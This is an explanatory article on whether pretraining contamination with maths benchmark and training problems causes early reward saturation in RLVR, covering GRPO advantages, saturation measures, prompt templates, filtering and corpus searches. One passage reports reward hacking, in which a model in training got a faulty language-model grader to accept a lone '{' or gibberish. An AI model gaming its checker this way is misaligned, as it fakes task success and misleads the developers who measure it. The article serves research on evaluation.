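# Benchmark contamination in pretraining data as a cause of early reward saturation in reinforcement learning

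## What is reward saturation, and what does pretraining contamination have to do with it?

Reward saturation is the point in a reinforcement learning run after which the average reward stays close to the highest value it reaches. When a language model trains on mathematics problems, the reward is usually given for a correct final answer, so the average reward reflects the share of attempts the model gets right. A curve that climbs fast and then flattens can mean that the model has learned what it can from the problems. It can also mean that the problems were in the text the model trained on before reinforcement learning, and that it is recalling the answers from memory. Pretraining contamination is the presence of such problems, or their answers or solutions, in that earlier text.

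### From pretraining to rewards

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model and by far the largest. The model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts its internal weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has had no separate training in following instructions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba on which much of the research in this area relies, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and its mathematical variant Qwen2.5-Math on about 1 trillion more. Nobody can read through a corpus of that size, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that web text on this scale includes GitHub repositories that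 contain benchmark problems alongside their official solutions.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the variant discussed here. Earlier methods scored responses with a second, learned model, while RLVR scores them with a program. Given a problem with a known answer, the model writes several responses, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the responses differ. The program extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training then updates the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with other problems.

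The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied RLVR directly to a base model, using 32 problems per training step and 16 responses to each problem. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule-based program could find it. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

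To decide which responses count as better, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response against the other responses to the same problem. The score is the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i and G is the number of responses in the group. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

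The share of correct responses in a group estimates the problem's pass rate, the probability that one sampled response is correct. The average pass rate over the training problems is the expected training reward, the quantity that saturates.

### One problem, three ways to earn the reward

Wu and colleagues quote a problem from MATH-500, a widely used test of 500 competition problems: for how many integers n greater than 1 is 2^24 a perfect n-th power? The answer is 7.

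A model can reach the answer by reasoning. The number 2^24 is a perfect n-th power exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has eight divisors: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24. The question excludes 1, so the answer is seven.

A model can also recall the 7 because the problem and its answer appeared together in its pretraining data. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of this problem, the model completed the question word for word, then wrote a tidy derivation ending in 7. Written-out steps are therefore poor evidence that the model used them to reach the answer.

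Reward hacking requires a flaw in the checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents training runs in which the model under training found answers that a language-model checker wrongly accepted, such as a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. With a checker like that, "{" would earn the same reward on the 2^24 problem as the count of divisors. Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that when rule-based checkers accept a maths answer they are right at least 99% of the time, and that most of their errors are rejections of correct answers in an unexpected form. DeepSeek did not use learned graders in its reasoning training because it had seen models exploit them.

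All three responses earn reward 1, and GRPO reinforces them equally if they appear in the same group. Recall differs from reward hacking because the answer is correct and the checker worked as designed. However, when the designer wants valid reasoning but checks only the answer, Gupta and Joshi count a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a checker error.

### When a run counts as saturated

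Rahman and colleagues give the definition that makes saturation measurable. Take the average training reward at every step and find the highest value in the run. The saturation step is the first step at which the average reaches 99% of that maximum:

t_sat = the first step t with r̄(t) ≥ 0.99 × r̄_max

The search excludes the last 50 steps to avoid odd effects at the end of a run. Steps before t_sat make up the pre-saturation phase, and steps from t_sat onward make up the post-saturation phase.

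The threshold is relative to the run's own best. A run that peaks at an average reward of 0.98 saturates at about 0.97, while one that peaks at 0.40 saturates at 0.396, with the model still failing most of the time. Low plateaus like this have ordinary causes. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), an account of training one small reasoning model, reports that plateaus could typically be traced to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were practically impossible for the model, or faults in the checker or data that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. Wrong reference answers can also lower the curve. When Rahman and colleagues deliberately corrupted part of the answer key, training reward was generally lower throughout. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't show how good the model has become, so the height of the plateau has to be reported with the step number.

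The measure is also somewhat fragile. It depends on the maximum of the whole run, so stopping a slowly improving run early gives it an earlier saturation step. One lucky batch can also push the average above the threshold before the curve has settled. Comparisons of saturation steps are most meaningful when the runs have the same length and similar batches.

Some papers apply the term "reward saturation" to single problems instead of whole runs. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), it means that all the responses to one prompt succeed, which removes the differences in reward that GRPO needs. A run can contain many saturated problems while its average reward is still rising because of the others. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports further gains from saturated problems when the model is given the beginning of one of its rare wrong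 responses and has to continue from there.

### What makes saturation premature

Early saturation can be harmless, since a strong model trained on easy problems will be near its maximum reward within a few dozen steps. Saturation is premature when training reward levels off without a matching gain on problems the model cannot have seen.

That condition involves a second curve, the score on a test. Rahman and colleagues measure the gain in test score between the start of training and the saturation step, and they treat a long rise in both curves as a sign that the run generalizes. In their experiments, the models with more mathematical pretraining saturated later, which fits poorly with the expectation that contamination flattens the curve. *RLoop* (2025) describes an unhealthy pattern in ordinary RLVR runs, where training reward and validation performance diverge and the model loses the ability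 to solve some problems while it learns to solve others.

Reward can also saturate without contamination if the model learns the answers through repeated exposure during the run itself, which is called in-run memorization. The smallest training sets used by Rahman and colleagues had eight problems, each repeated eight times in every batch, which gave the model ample opportunity to memorize them. DeepSeek's run, by contrast, made 1.6 passes through the data in 10,400 steps. High reward on a problem's first appearance in a run cannot come from in-run memorization, unless the dataset contains duplicates.

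### Three kinds of overlap

The word "contamination" covers several situations with different effects on the two curves.

**Training problems in the pretraining data.** If a problem in the reinforcement learning set was also in the pretraining text, the model may answer it from memory, so training reward rises without the model learning a new skill. Of the three overlaps, this is the one that could directly cause premature saturation. It is also likely to be common, because RLVR datasets draw on a small pool of public material. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million training items and attributed over 99.7% of them to 20 original sources, including books, websites and competitions. They did not search any pretraining corpus, but it is fair to infer that this material, which has been public for years, is in the pretraining data.

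Developers' usual precautions do little about it. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba's researchers filtered the pretraining data against datasets such as MATH (the competition collection behind MATH-500) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), looking for shared runs of 13 tokens. This kind of filter can remove benchmark problems, but it leaves in problems that belong to no benchmark and that somebody later picks for reinforcement learning.

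When test problems appear in the pretraining data, the test score goes up but the training reward is unaffected. A researcher would use that test score to check whether the training reward reflects skill. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists benchmark contamination as one of three confounds behind reported RLVR gains, along with unequal sampling budgets and models that turn abstentions into confident guesses. Several widely cited gains shrank or vanished when all three were controlled for.

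If the reinforcement learning set contains test problems, the model trains on the test itself, and its test score rises even if pretraining was clean. Huang and colleagues matched their items against 14 mathematics benchmarks and counted 36,148 leaks, some of them in datasets that included whole benchmarks. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) audited sixteen reinforcement learning datasets, with 1,673,514 items in total, against six benchmarks and found far fewer. The most reliable of eight removal rules, which uses a language model to judge doubtful pairs, flagged 1,314 items, or 0.08%.

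The difference comes partly from the choice of benchmarks and partly from what counts as a match. Huang and colleagues counted pairs with a similarity of 90% or more. Xin had reviewers check which items a similarity rule would remove from a sample. At a threshold of 0.90, 3 of the 7 items were different problems, and at 0.80, 52 of 59 were. These small samples suggest that similarity counts overstate contamination in mathematics, where many problems share a template. Even so, a tiny share of the training data can matter for the test, since Xin's six benchmarks contain only 1,949 problems in total.

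Pretraining data can easily overlap with both the RL training set and the test set. Suppose a pretraining corpus contains the whole MATH collection, and a researcher then trains the model on the MATH training split and tests it on MATH-500. Training reward rises and flattens early, the test score rises with it, and the run appears successful. Researchers can distinguish this run from one in which the model really improved only by testing on problems written or generated after the model's training data was collected.

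### What exactly leaked

How much a leak helps depends on what was in the text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes matches within the question, within the answer, and across both. This distinction matters for RLVR because the reward depends only on the final answer. If only the question leaked, the wording is familiar but the model still has to find the answer. If the answer leaked with it, the model can earn the reward by recalling a token or two. With a full worked solution, the model can also recall the steps and appear to be reasoning.

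However, long solutions are harder to reproduce. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including solutions. With up to about 10 copies, accuracy stayed near that of an uncontaminated model, but it jumped to its maximum at around 100 copies. They then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut their largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. DeepSeek sampled at temperature 1 during reinforcement learning. If the result carries over, a model in an RLVR run should reproduce a memorized answer much more reliably than a memorized page of algebra.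 It may not, because the largest of these models had 344 million parameters and RLVR studies typically use models of 1.5 billion or more.

A paraphrase leaks the same content in different words and gets past most filters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveys the decontamination methods that leading developers have disclosed and finds that every named method compares strings of text. In Xin's audit, exact matching caught only 7% of the confirmed leaks among candidate pairs from held-out datasets, and adding looser text matching raised that to 30%.

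Xin labels pairs in which the same problem appears with different numbers separately from true leaks. Replacing 2^24 with 2^36 changes the answer from 7 to 8, so a model that recites 7 earns no reward, but replacing it with 3^24 leaves the answer at 7, and the recited answer is still rewarded.

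## How do recalled answers flatten a reward curve?

Under GRPO, when the model recalls a problem's answer every time, it earns full reward and the problem produces no update. If much of the training set is like this, the average reward is high and has little room to rise. How the reward reaches that plateau depends on whether the model can already state its recalled answers in a form the checker accepts.

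### Groups that produce no gradient

Suppose a problem has pass rate p and the group has G responses. The chance that all of them are correct is p^G, and the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^G, so:

P(all rewards agree) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

In both cases the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula is undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no gradient. Only the KL penalty can still change the model. This optional term keeps the model close to a reference version, usually the one it started from.

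*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 responses to each MATH problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and collected 190 problems that the model either always solved or always failed. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

With groups of 8, a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 produces a group containing both correct and incorrect answers 57% of the time. This falls to 15% at a pass rate of 0.98 and below 1% at 0.999. Doubling the group size to 16 raises the first two figures to 81% and 28%, but takes twice as much sampling compute.

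A problem's influence also weakens before its groups become uniform. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* derives the weight that GRPO gives each problem. If a share p of the responses in a large group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying this advantage by p gives √(p(1 − p)), and the wrong responses give the same amount with the opposite sign. The weight peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.14 at p = 0.98.

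A problem's weight in the update would fall faster if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The weight would then be p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and would drop from 0.25 to 0.02 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.98. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the division because it gives very easy and very hard problems extra influence, and they remove it in a variant called Dr. GRPO. For a group with 7 correct responses out of 8, standard GRPO gives the one failure an advantage of −2.65 and each success +0.38. On a recalled problem, the failure is probably the response that departed from the memorized answer, so the few updates that remain should make recall more reliable.

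### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers. The model can recall the answers to 60% of the training problems and has to work out the other 40%. Each problem gets a group of 8 responses. At the start of training, the model puts its recalled answers in the required box only half the time, so the recallable problems have a pass rate of 0.5. The other problems have a pass rate of 0.2.

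In a typical group for a recallable problem, four responses put the right answer in the box and four state it outside the box. The boxed answers get an advantage of +1 and the unboxed ones −1, so the update teaches the model to use the box. Because this habit applies to every problem, the model can learn it quickly, and the pass rate on recallable problems jumps to 0.98. For simplicity, the example keeps the pass rate on the other problems at 0.2.

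| | At the start | Once the format is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, recallable problems (60%) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Pass rate, other problems (40%) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean reward | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Groups with a gradient, recallable problems | 99% | 15% |
| Groups with a gradient, other problems | 83% | 83% |
| Groups with a gradient, all problems | 93% | 42% |

The mean reward rises by about three quarters and then levels off, although the model has learned no mathematics. Even perfect recall would raise the mean reward by only another 0.012.

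Whether this run counts as saturated depends on the other 40% of problems. Under the 99% threshold, the jump is the saturation point only if the mean reward never climbs much above 0.67. If the mean reward on the other problems rose from just 0.20 to 0.22, the saturation step would come later. Recall therefore produces early saturation only when the other problems improve slowly.

Missing gradients contribute to that slow progress only indirectly, since the other problems produce mixed groups as often as before. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that each batch contains fewer useful problems as more of them reach perfect accuracy, which makes the update smaller and noisier. With *DAPO*'s batch size of 512 problems, the number of useful groups in the example would fall from about 475 to 216.

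Evidence from real runs also suggests that hard problems improve slowly for reasons other than a lack of updates. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each prompt contributed an update in runs with groups of 8. Prompts that improved slowly contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. All 156 slow prompts it examined contributed at least one update across the five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt. The easy prompts contributed most often, so most of them probably did not have pass rates close to 1. Well-memorized problems would have pass rates close to 1 and would contribute updates less often.

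If the model can already box its recalled answers, the reward doesn't jump. In the example, the mean reward would be 0.67 and 42% of groups would have a gradient from step 0, and the curve would stay flat unless the model improved on the other problems. A flat curve is harder to mistake for learning. A jump doesn't prove recall, though, because a model that solves problems by reasoning but forgets the box would show the same early rise.

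### When the prompt format hides recall

Formatting problems can lower a base model's score by far more than an occasional missing answer box would. Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, which is fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Models with chat training have seen this text many times, but a base model may not handle it well.

Wu and colleagues measured how the official chat template affects MATH-500 scores under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% with it and 67.6% without. The instruction-tuned version of the maths model, which had trained on text in the template, scored 82.2% with it and 83.6% without, so the template lowers scores mainly for base models.

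An RLVR run that uses the template therefore starts more than 20 points below the score the base model gets from the bare question. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template. Accuracy converged on that bare-question score.

The template also suppresses recall. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the correct answer 53.6% of the time without the template but only 20.2% with it. Testing for memorization with the template will therefore miss much of it. Wu and colleagues attribute the jump in test accuracy to the base model already assigning high probability to the right answers but low probability to the answer format, so it can retrieve the answers once it has learned the format. They argue that this happens even under random rewards because of how GRPO clips its updates.

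Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect with the template from *DeepSeek-R1*, which requires reasoning and an answer in separate tags. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with that template, 50.6% with Qwen's own and 69.0% with none. They suspect that Alibaba pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a question with no template most closely matches the pretraining text and is the best cue for whatever the model memorized.

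They also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under each of the three conditions, using four question sets of different difficulty. With a suitable question set, the model reached an average of about 40% across five benchmarks under every condition. Before training, it scored 24.2% with Qwen's template and 33.1% without a template. A little over half of the gain with Qwen's template was therefore a return to existing ability, and the rest was new. The best final result with that template came from training on GSM8K, whose questions are much easier than the tests. The model is unlikely to have learned the test answers from these questions, which supports the view that training brought out something it already had.

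A jump that ends at the no-template score shows that the model had the ability before training, but it takes a separate test to show that the ability was recall. In Wu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete any 2025 AIME question from its first 60%, which suggests it had not memorized them, yet it solved 5 of the 30 problems without the template and 2 with it. On LiveMathBench, another recent test, it scored 7% without the template and 5% with it. These differences are small, but they suggest that a bad template can disrupt reasoning as well as memory. Scoring can also affect the results, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

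### Dropping groups that all agree

The most direct response to groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong is to discard them. *DAPO* does this with dynamic sampling, which draws extra problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. In its experiments, the share of problems with perfect accuracy kept rising during training, as expected from the mechanism. Adding dynamic sampling to a system that already had several other improvements raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

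The effect on recalled problems depends on whether the model has learned the format. In the worked example, recallable problems almost always give mixed groups before the model learns the format, and they make up 64% of the filtered batch. Afterwards they make up 21%. Dynamic sampling therefore does not prevent the early jump, but it does shift training toward the other problems once the jump is over. It also requires more sampling at that point, since filling a batch of 512 takes about 1,212 problems instead of 552.

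Dynamic sampling can also hide the saturation if the training software reports the average reward only for the groups it keeps. In the example, this figure would fall from 0.41 to 0.37 while the true average rose from 0.38 to 0.67. To look for early saturation in such a run, researchers need the rewards from before filtering.

The reward curve has limited value. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team found that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting the training set. Recall from pretraining would produce the same mismatch, but they did not test for it. They did accidentally create an obstacle to recall when they rewrote problems to have integer answers, which are easier to check. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 now asks for the sum of the three numbers in that expression, which is 19. A model that recalls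 the published answer must still do this easy addition to earn the reward.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems, because a fixed-size group of responses to a hard problem rarely includes a success. It instead samples more responses to the harder problems. This would direct most of the extra computation to problems the model cannot recall, where it is probably most useful. *LEEPS* (2026) tries to avoid wasted sampling by predicting, before the model answers, which problems will produce both correct and incorrect responses.

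Other methods keep the uniform groups and create a signal for them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one, RL-ZVP, which computes non-zero advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. On a recalled problem, the model then gets an update that GRPO would have skipped.

### Filtering by initial pass rate

A simpler option is to filter once, before training. The researcher samples several responses to each problem from the starting model and removes problems it solves or fails nearly every time. Rahman and colleagues, for example, select problems by solve count.

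Filtering by pass rate removes fully recalled problems but keeps partly recalled ones. A problem that the model answers from memory half the time has a pass rate of 0.5, which the filter is designed to keep. The same memorized problem might have a pass rate of 0.98 as a bare question and 0.5 inside a template, so whether it survives the filter can depend on the prompt format. Once the model learns the format during training, the problem saturates despite the filter.

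*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* compares filters for selecting training problems. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. The model was right 82.6% of the time. It never failed on 2,455 problems, failed between one and seven times on 2,147, and failed more often on the remaining 2,898. The researchers then trained it on different selections of these problems and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

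| Training data | Problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 40.6% |
| Full MATH training set | 7,500 | 40.9% |
| MATH problems with one to seven failures | 2,147 | 40.7% |
| MATH problems with eight or more failures | 2,898 | 41.7% |
| Problems from a harder dataset, solved about half the time | 2,147 | 44.0% |
| MATH problems with one to seven failures, plus failure prefixes | 2,147 | 44.5% |

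Removing the saturated MATH problems helped only slightly, while switching to medium-difficulty problems from another dataset helped a lot. The researchers suggest that many of the remaining MATH problems may have become saturated soon after training began. This could happen because the model partly recalled the answers or because the problems were easy to learn, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

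### Starting from a wrong turn

The last row of the table shows failure-prefix conditioning, which makes saturated problems difficult again by having the model continue from a partial wrong response. For each of the 2,147 problems with one to seven failures, the researchers took one wrong response and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They had the model continue from each of these prefixes 32 times and kept the one whose success rate was closest to 50%.

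The method produced the highest average in the table, using problems that had been almost useless in their original form. It does not need precise tuning, since cutting every wrong response at a fixed fraction of its length gave averages of 43.9% to 44.3%. When performance levelled off, the researchers collected new failures from the improved model and trained on them, raising the average to 45.0%.

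The method also changed how the model handles mistakes. When given the first 30% of a wrong solution, the starting model lost 12.0 points of accuracy, while the trained model lost 6.5. But the trained model also gained less from a correct beginning, 12.1 points compared with 20.0. It seems to have become more likely to abandon the reasoning it is given, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

Finding the failures takes the most computation. Sampling 128 responses to every problem took 3.32 billion tokens, and choosing the prefixes took another 1.94 billion. The researchers estimate that stopping at the first failure and testing fewer prefixes would reduce these figures to 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion.

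The method leaves out the 2,455 problems on which the model never failed, which probably include the most thoroughly memorized ones. If a problem has a pass rate of 0.98, like those in the worked example, the model would usually fail it at least once in 128 attempts, so it would be included. The flawed beginning then takes the model away from any solution it has memorized, which should make reciting the steps harder. But the model could still ignore the beginning and state an answer it remembers, and the checker would reward that as a recovery.

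The benchmark results are some evidence that the model learned more than this. Its score rose from 24.0% to 27.1% on the 2025 AIME and from 14.2% to 15.4% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. These were the most recent competitions in the evaluation and the least likely to be in the model's pretraining data. The largest gain, 7.4 points, was on older problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, where recall is harder to rule out.

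## How much training and test mathematics is already in pretraining data?

A model can recall an answer only if the answer was in its training text. Researchers have searched open corpora for problems from the MATH benchmark and found matches for 0.6% to 8% of those they checked, depending on the corpus and on what counts as a match. These searches miss reworded copies, and outsiders cannot search private corpora, such as Alibaba's for Qwen. Most searches look for test problems, but early reward saturation depends on the problems used for reinforcement learning.

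### How a text search finds copies

The standard method is to search the pretraining corpus for every n-gram (run of n consecutive words or tokens) in a test problem. The problem has a hit if any of its n-grams occurs in the corpus.

The MATH test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" It has nine words, so with n = 8 there are two windows, one without the final "11" and one without the opening "How". A web page that asks the same question about multiples of 13 contains the first window, so the search reports a hit, although the answer for 13 is 69 and the answer for 11 is 81.

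With n = 9, the false alarm disappears, but changing one word is now enough to make the search miss a copy. The MATH training set contains the same question worded as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The longest run the two versions share is "How many", so any search with n above 2 misses the match. With n = 13, the question is too short to fill one window, so the search misses even an exact copy unless it handles short texts separately.

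Mathematical notation also makes matching harder. The same power may appear as 2^24, 2^{24} or 2**24 on different pages, and none of these forms matches the others. A translation usually shares only numbers and symbols with the original.

Measured contamination depends heavily on the n-gram length used for matching. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics from wireless communications research, the share of test problems with no match in a corpus of scientific papers rose from 33.0% with 8-grams to 98.8% with 15-grams. The paper uses 13-grams because other researchers do, and describes this as a working threshold that has not been shown to be the best.

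Searches for short text overlaps tend to catch stock phrases. An 8-gram search in *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long chains of reasoning, flagged three MATH-500 problems, but all three matches turned out to be common wording such as "find the value of x such that".

### What the open corpora contain

In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained mathematics models on a corpus they also published, and searched it for test problems. They counted a hit when a test problem shared any 30-gram with a document. OpenWebMath, the corpus's collection of mathematical web pages, had hits for 348 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, or about 7%, but for only 2 GSM8K problems.

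They then inspected 100 of the MATH hits by hand. Forty-nine pages had the same answer as the benchmark but a different solution, and one had the benchmark's own solution. Another 41 had no solution, and the remaining nine had a missing or wrong answer. Half of the pages therefore gave the correct answer, which is all a model needs to earn the reward. A search for the official solutions would have missed most of these 50 pages, since only 34 official solutions had a hit in OpenWebMath.

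Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched much more text with a stricter rule. They indexed 46 terabytes of text from two established pretraining corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and from three 2025 releases of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many pretraining corpora draw. They cut each question into strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and calculated the share of strings that occur in the corpus:

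η = (strings found at least once) / (all strings in the question)

They call a question "dirty" if η is at least 80%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "clean" below 20%. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in three mathematics tests.

| Test | Questions checked | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl 2025-05 | Common Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
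| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The older corpora show zeros for AIME 2024 because the competition had not yet taken place. The two Common Crawl columns come from crawls made within the same three months, yet the figure for MATH-500 is 13 times higher in one, while the figure for GSM8K is higher in the other. Each crawl evidently covers a different part of the web, so a developer who combines many crawls could collect far more of a test than any single column suggests. Filtering counteracts this. DCLM-baseline is filtered from about a decade of crawls and contains only 3.2% of MATH-500.

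Mathematics was clean compared with other subjects. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 40.1% of passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, were dirty.

Xu and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the answer appeared with the question. Across all 24 benchmarks, the model found the question and answer together, in the benchmark's own format, for 82.6% of dirty entries in DCLM-baseline and 58% in the first 2025 crawl. False alarms made up 1% to 3% of dirty entries. The search is case-sensitive and finds only exact matches, so the true overlap is probably higher than the table shows.

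### Overlap did not raise Llemma's scores

A problem can be in the corpus without the model having memorized it. Azerbayev and colleagues compared their 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH problems that had a 30-gram match in the corpus with its accuracy on those that didn't, at each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | Problems with a hit | Accuracy with a hit | Accuracy without a hit |
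|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11 | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Level 2 | 28 | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Level 3 | 56 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Level 4 | 94 | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| Level 5 | 181 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The percentages imply that the model solved 60 of the 370 problems with a hit. At the rate it solved other problems of the same level, it would have solved about 60. Chance could move this number by about seven in either direction, so the result is consistent with a small benefit but not with widespread recall.

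Overall, the model solved 16% of the problems with a hit and 25% of the whole test, but almost half of the problems with a hit were at the hardest level. Without splitting the results by difficulty, contamination would appear to lower scores.

The contamination probably didn't help because the model saw each problem too few times. The 348 problems with hits in OpenWebMath appeared in 717 documents, about two per problem. The model trained on 50 billion tokens from a corpus of 55 billion, so it probably saw most of these pages only once or twice. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, accuracy stayed near the uncontaminated level until the training text contained more than about 10 copies of the test. But their largest model had about a hundredth as many parameters as this one, and larger models generally benefit more from the same number of copies.

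The same experiments suggest that a text affects a model's predictions long before the model can recite it. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A single copy of the test set in the pretraining data brought almost every model's loss on it below their estimate for a model trained on unlimited clean data, but did not improve accuracy. Further training on new text weakened the effect of contamination, as did fine-tuning on the MATH training set when pretraining had included more than 10 copies of the test set. A count of matching pages is therefore a poor guide to recall without the number of copies and their place in the training order.

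### Reworded problems

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the clearest early demonstration that string searches are not enough to detect contamination, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword test questions and try again whenever an overlap check still flagged the result. In one GSM8K question, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and a 10-gram search did not detect the new version.

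They then fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama 2 models on the reworded GSM8K questions and tested them on the originals. Accuracy rose from 14.6% to 86.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 28.7% to 95.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training on the original test questions gave 100%, so training on the reworded ones gave most of the same benefit.

This result does not carry over directly to pretraining. Fine-tuning trains on a small set of examples, often over many passes, while a reworded problem in a pretraining corpus is a tiny part of trillions of tokens. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained on exact copies gained nothing on reworded versions, although differences in model size could also explain this.

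Embeddings can help find reworded copies. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A researcher can then flag every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but no single threshold works for all subjects. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 was reasonable for abstract algebra questions but would miss reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. One embedding model detected reworded English algebra questions almost perfectly but did worse than random guessing on Chinese translations.

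To solve this, they used embeddings only to find the training items most similar to each test question, then had GPT-4 decide whether each pair was really the same problem. They found reworded versions of 769 MATH test problems, 15.4% of the test set, in MathInstruct, a fine-tuning dataset. They found another 79 in MATH's own training set, including the question about multiples of 11.

Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes embedding every document in a pretraining corpus of 133 billion tokens and comparing each one with MATH, GSM8K and two general benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar search of the data used after pretraining, again with a language model as the final judge. The search removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, but these samples matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

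*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* extends the search to Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The researchers searched 1% of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data for items that, whatever their wording, would teach a model to solve a test problem. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

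That definition of a duplicate is broad because it includes more general problems with the same method. Simple tasks such as flattening a nested list will also turn up in any large collection of code. The search did not cover mathematics tests, and the share of duplicates could be much lower for difficult competition problems.

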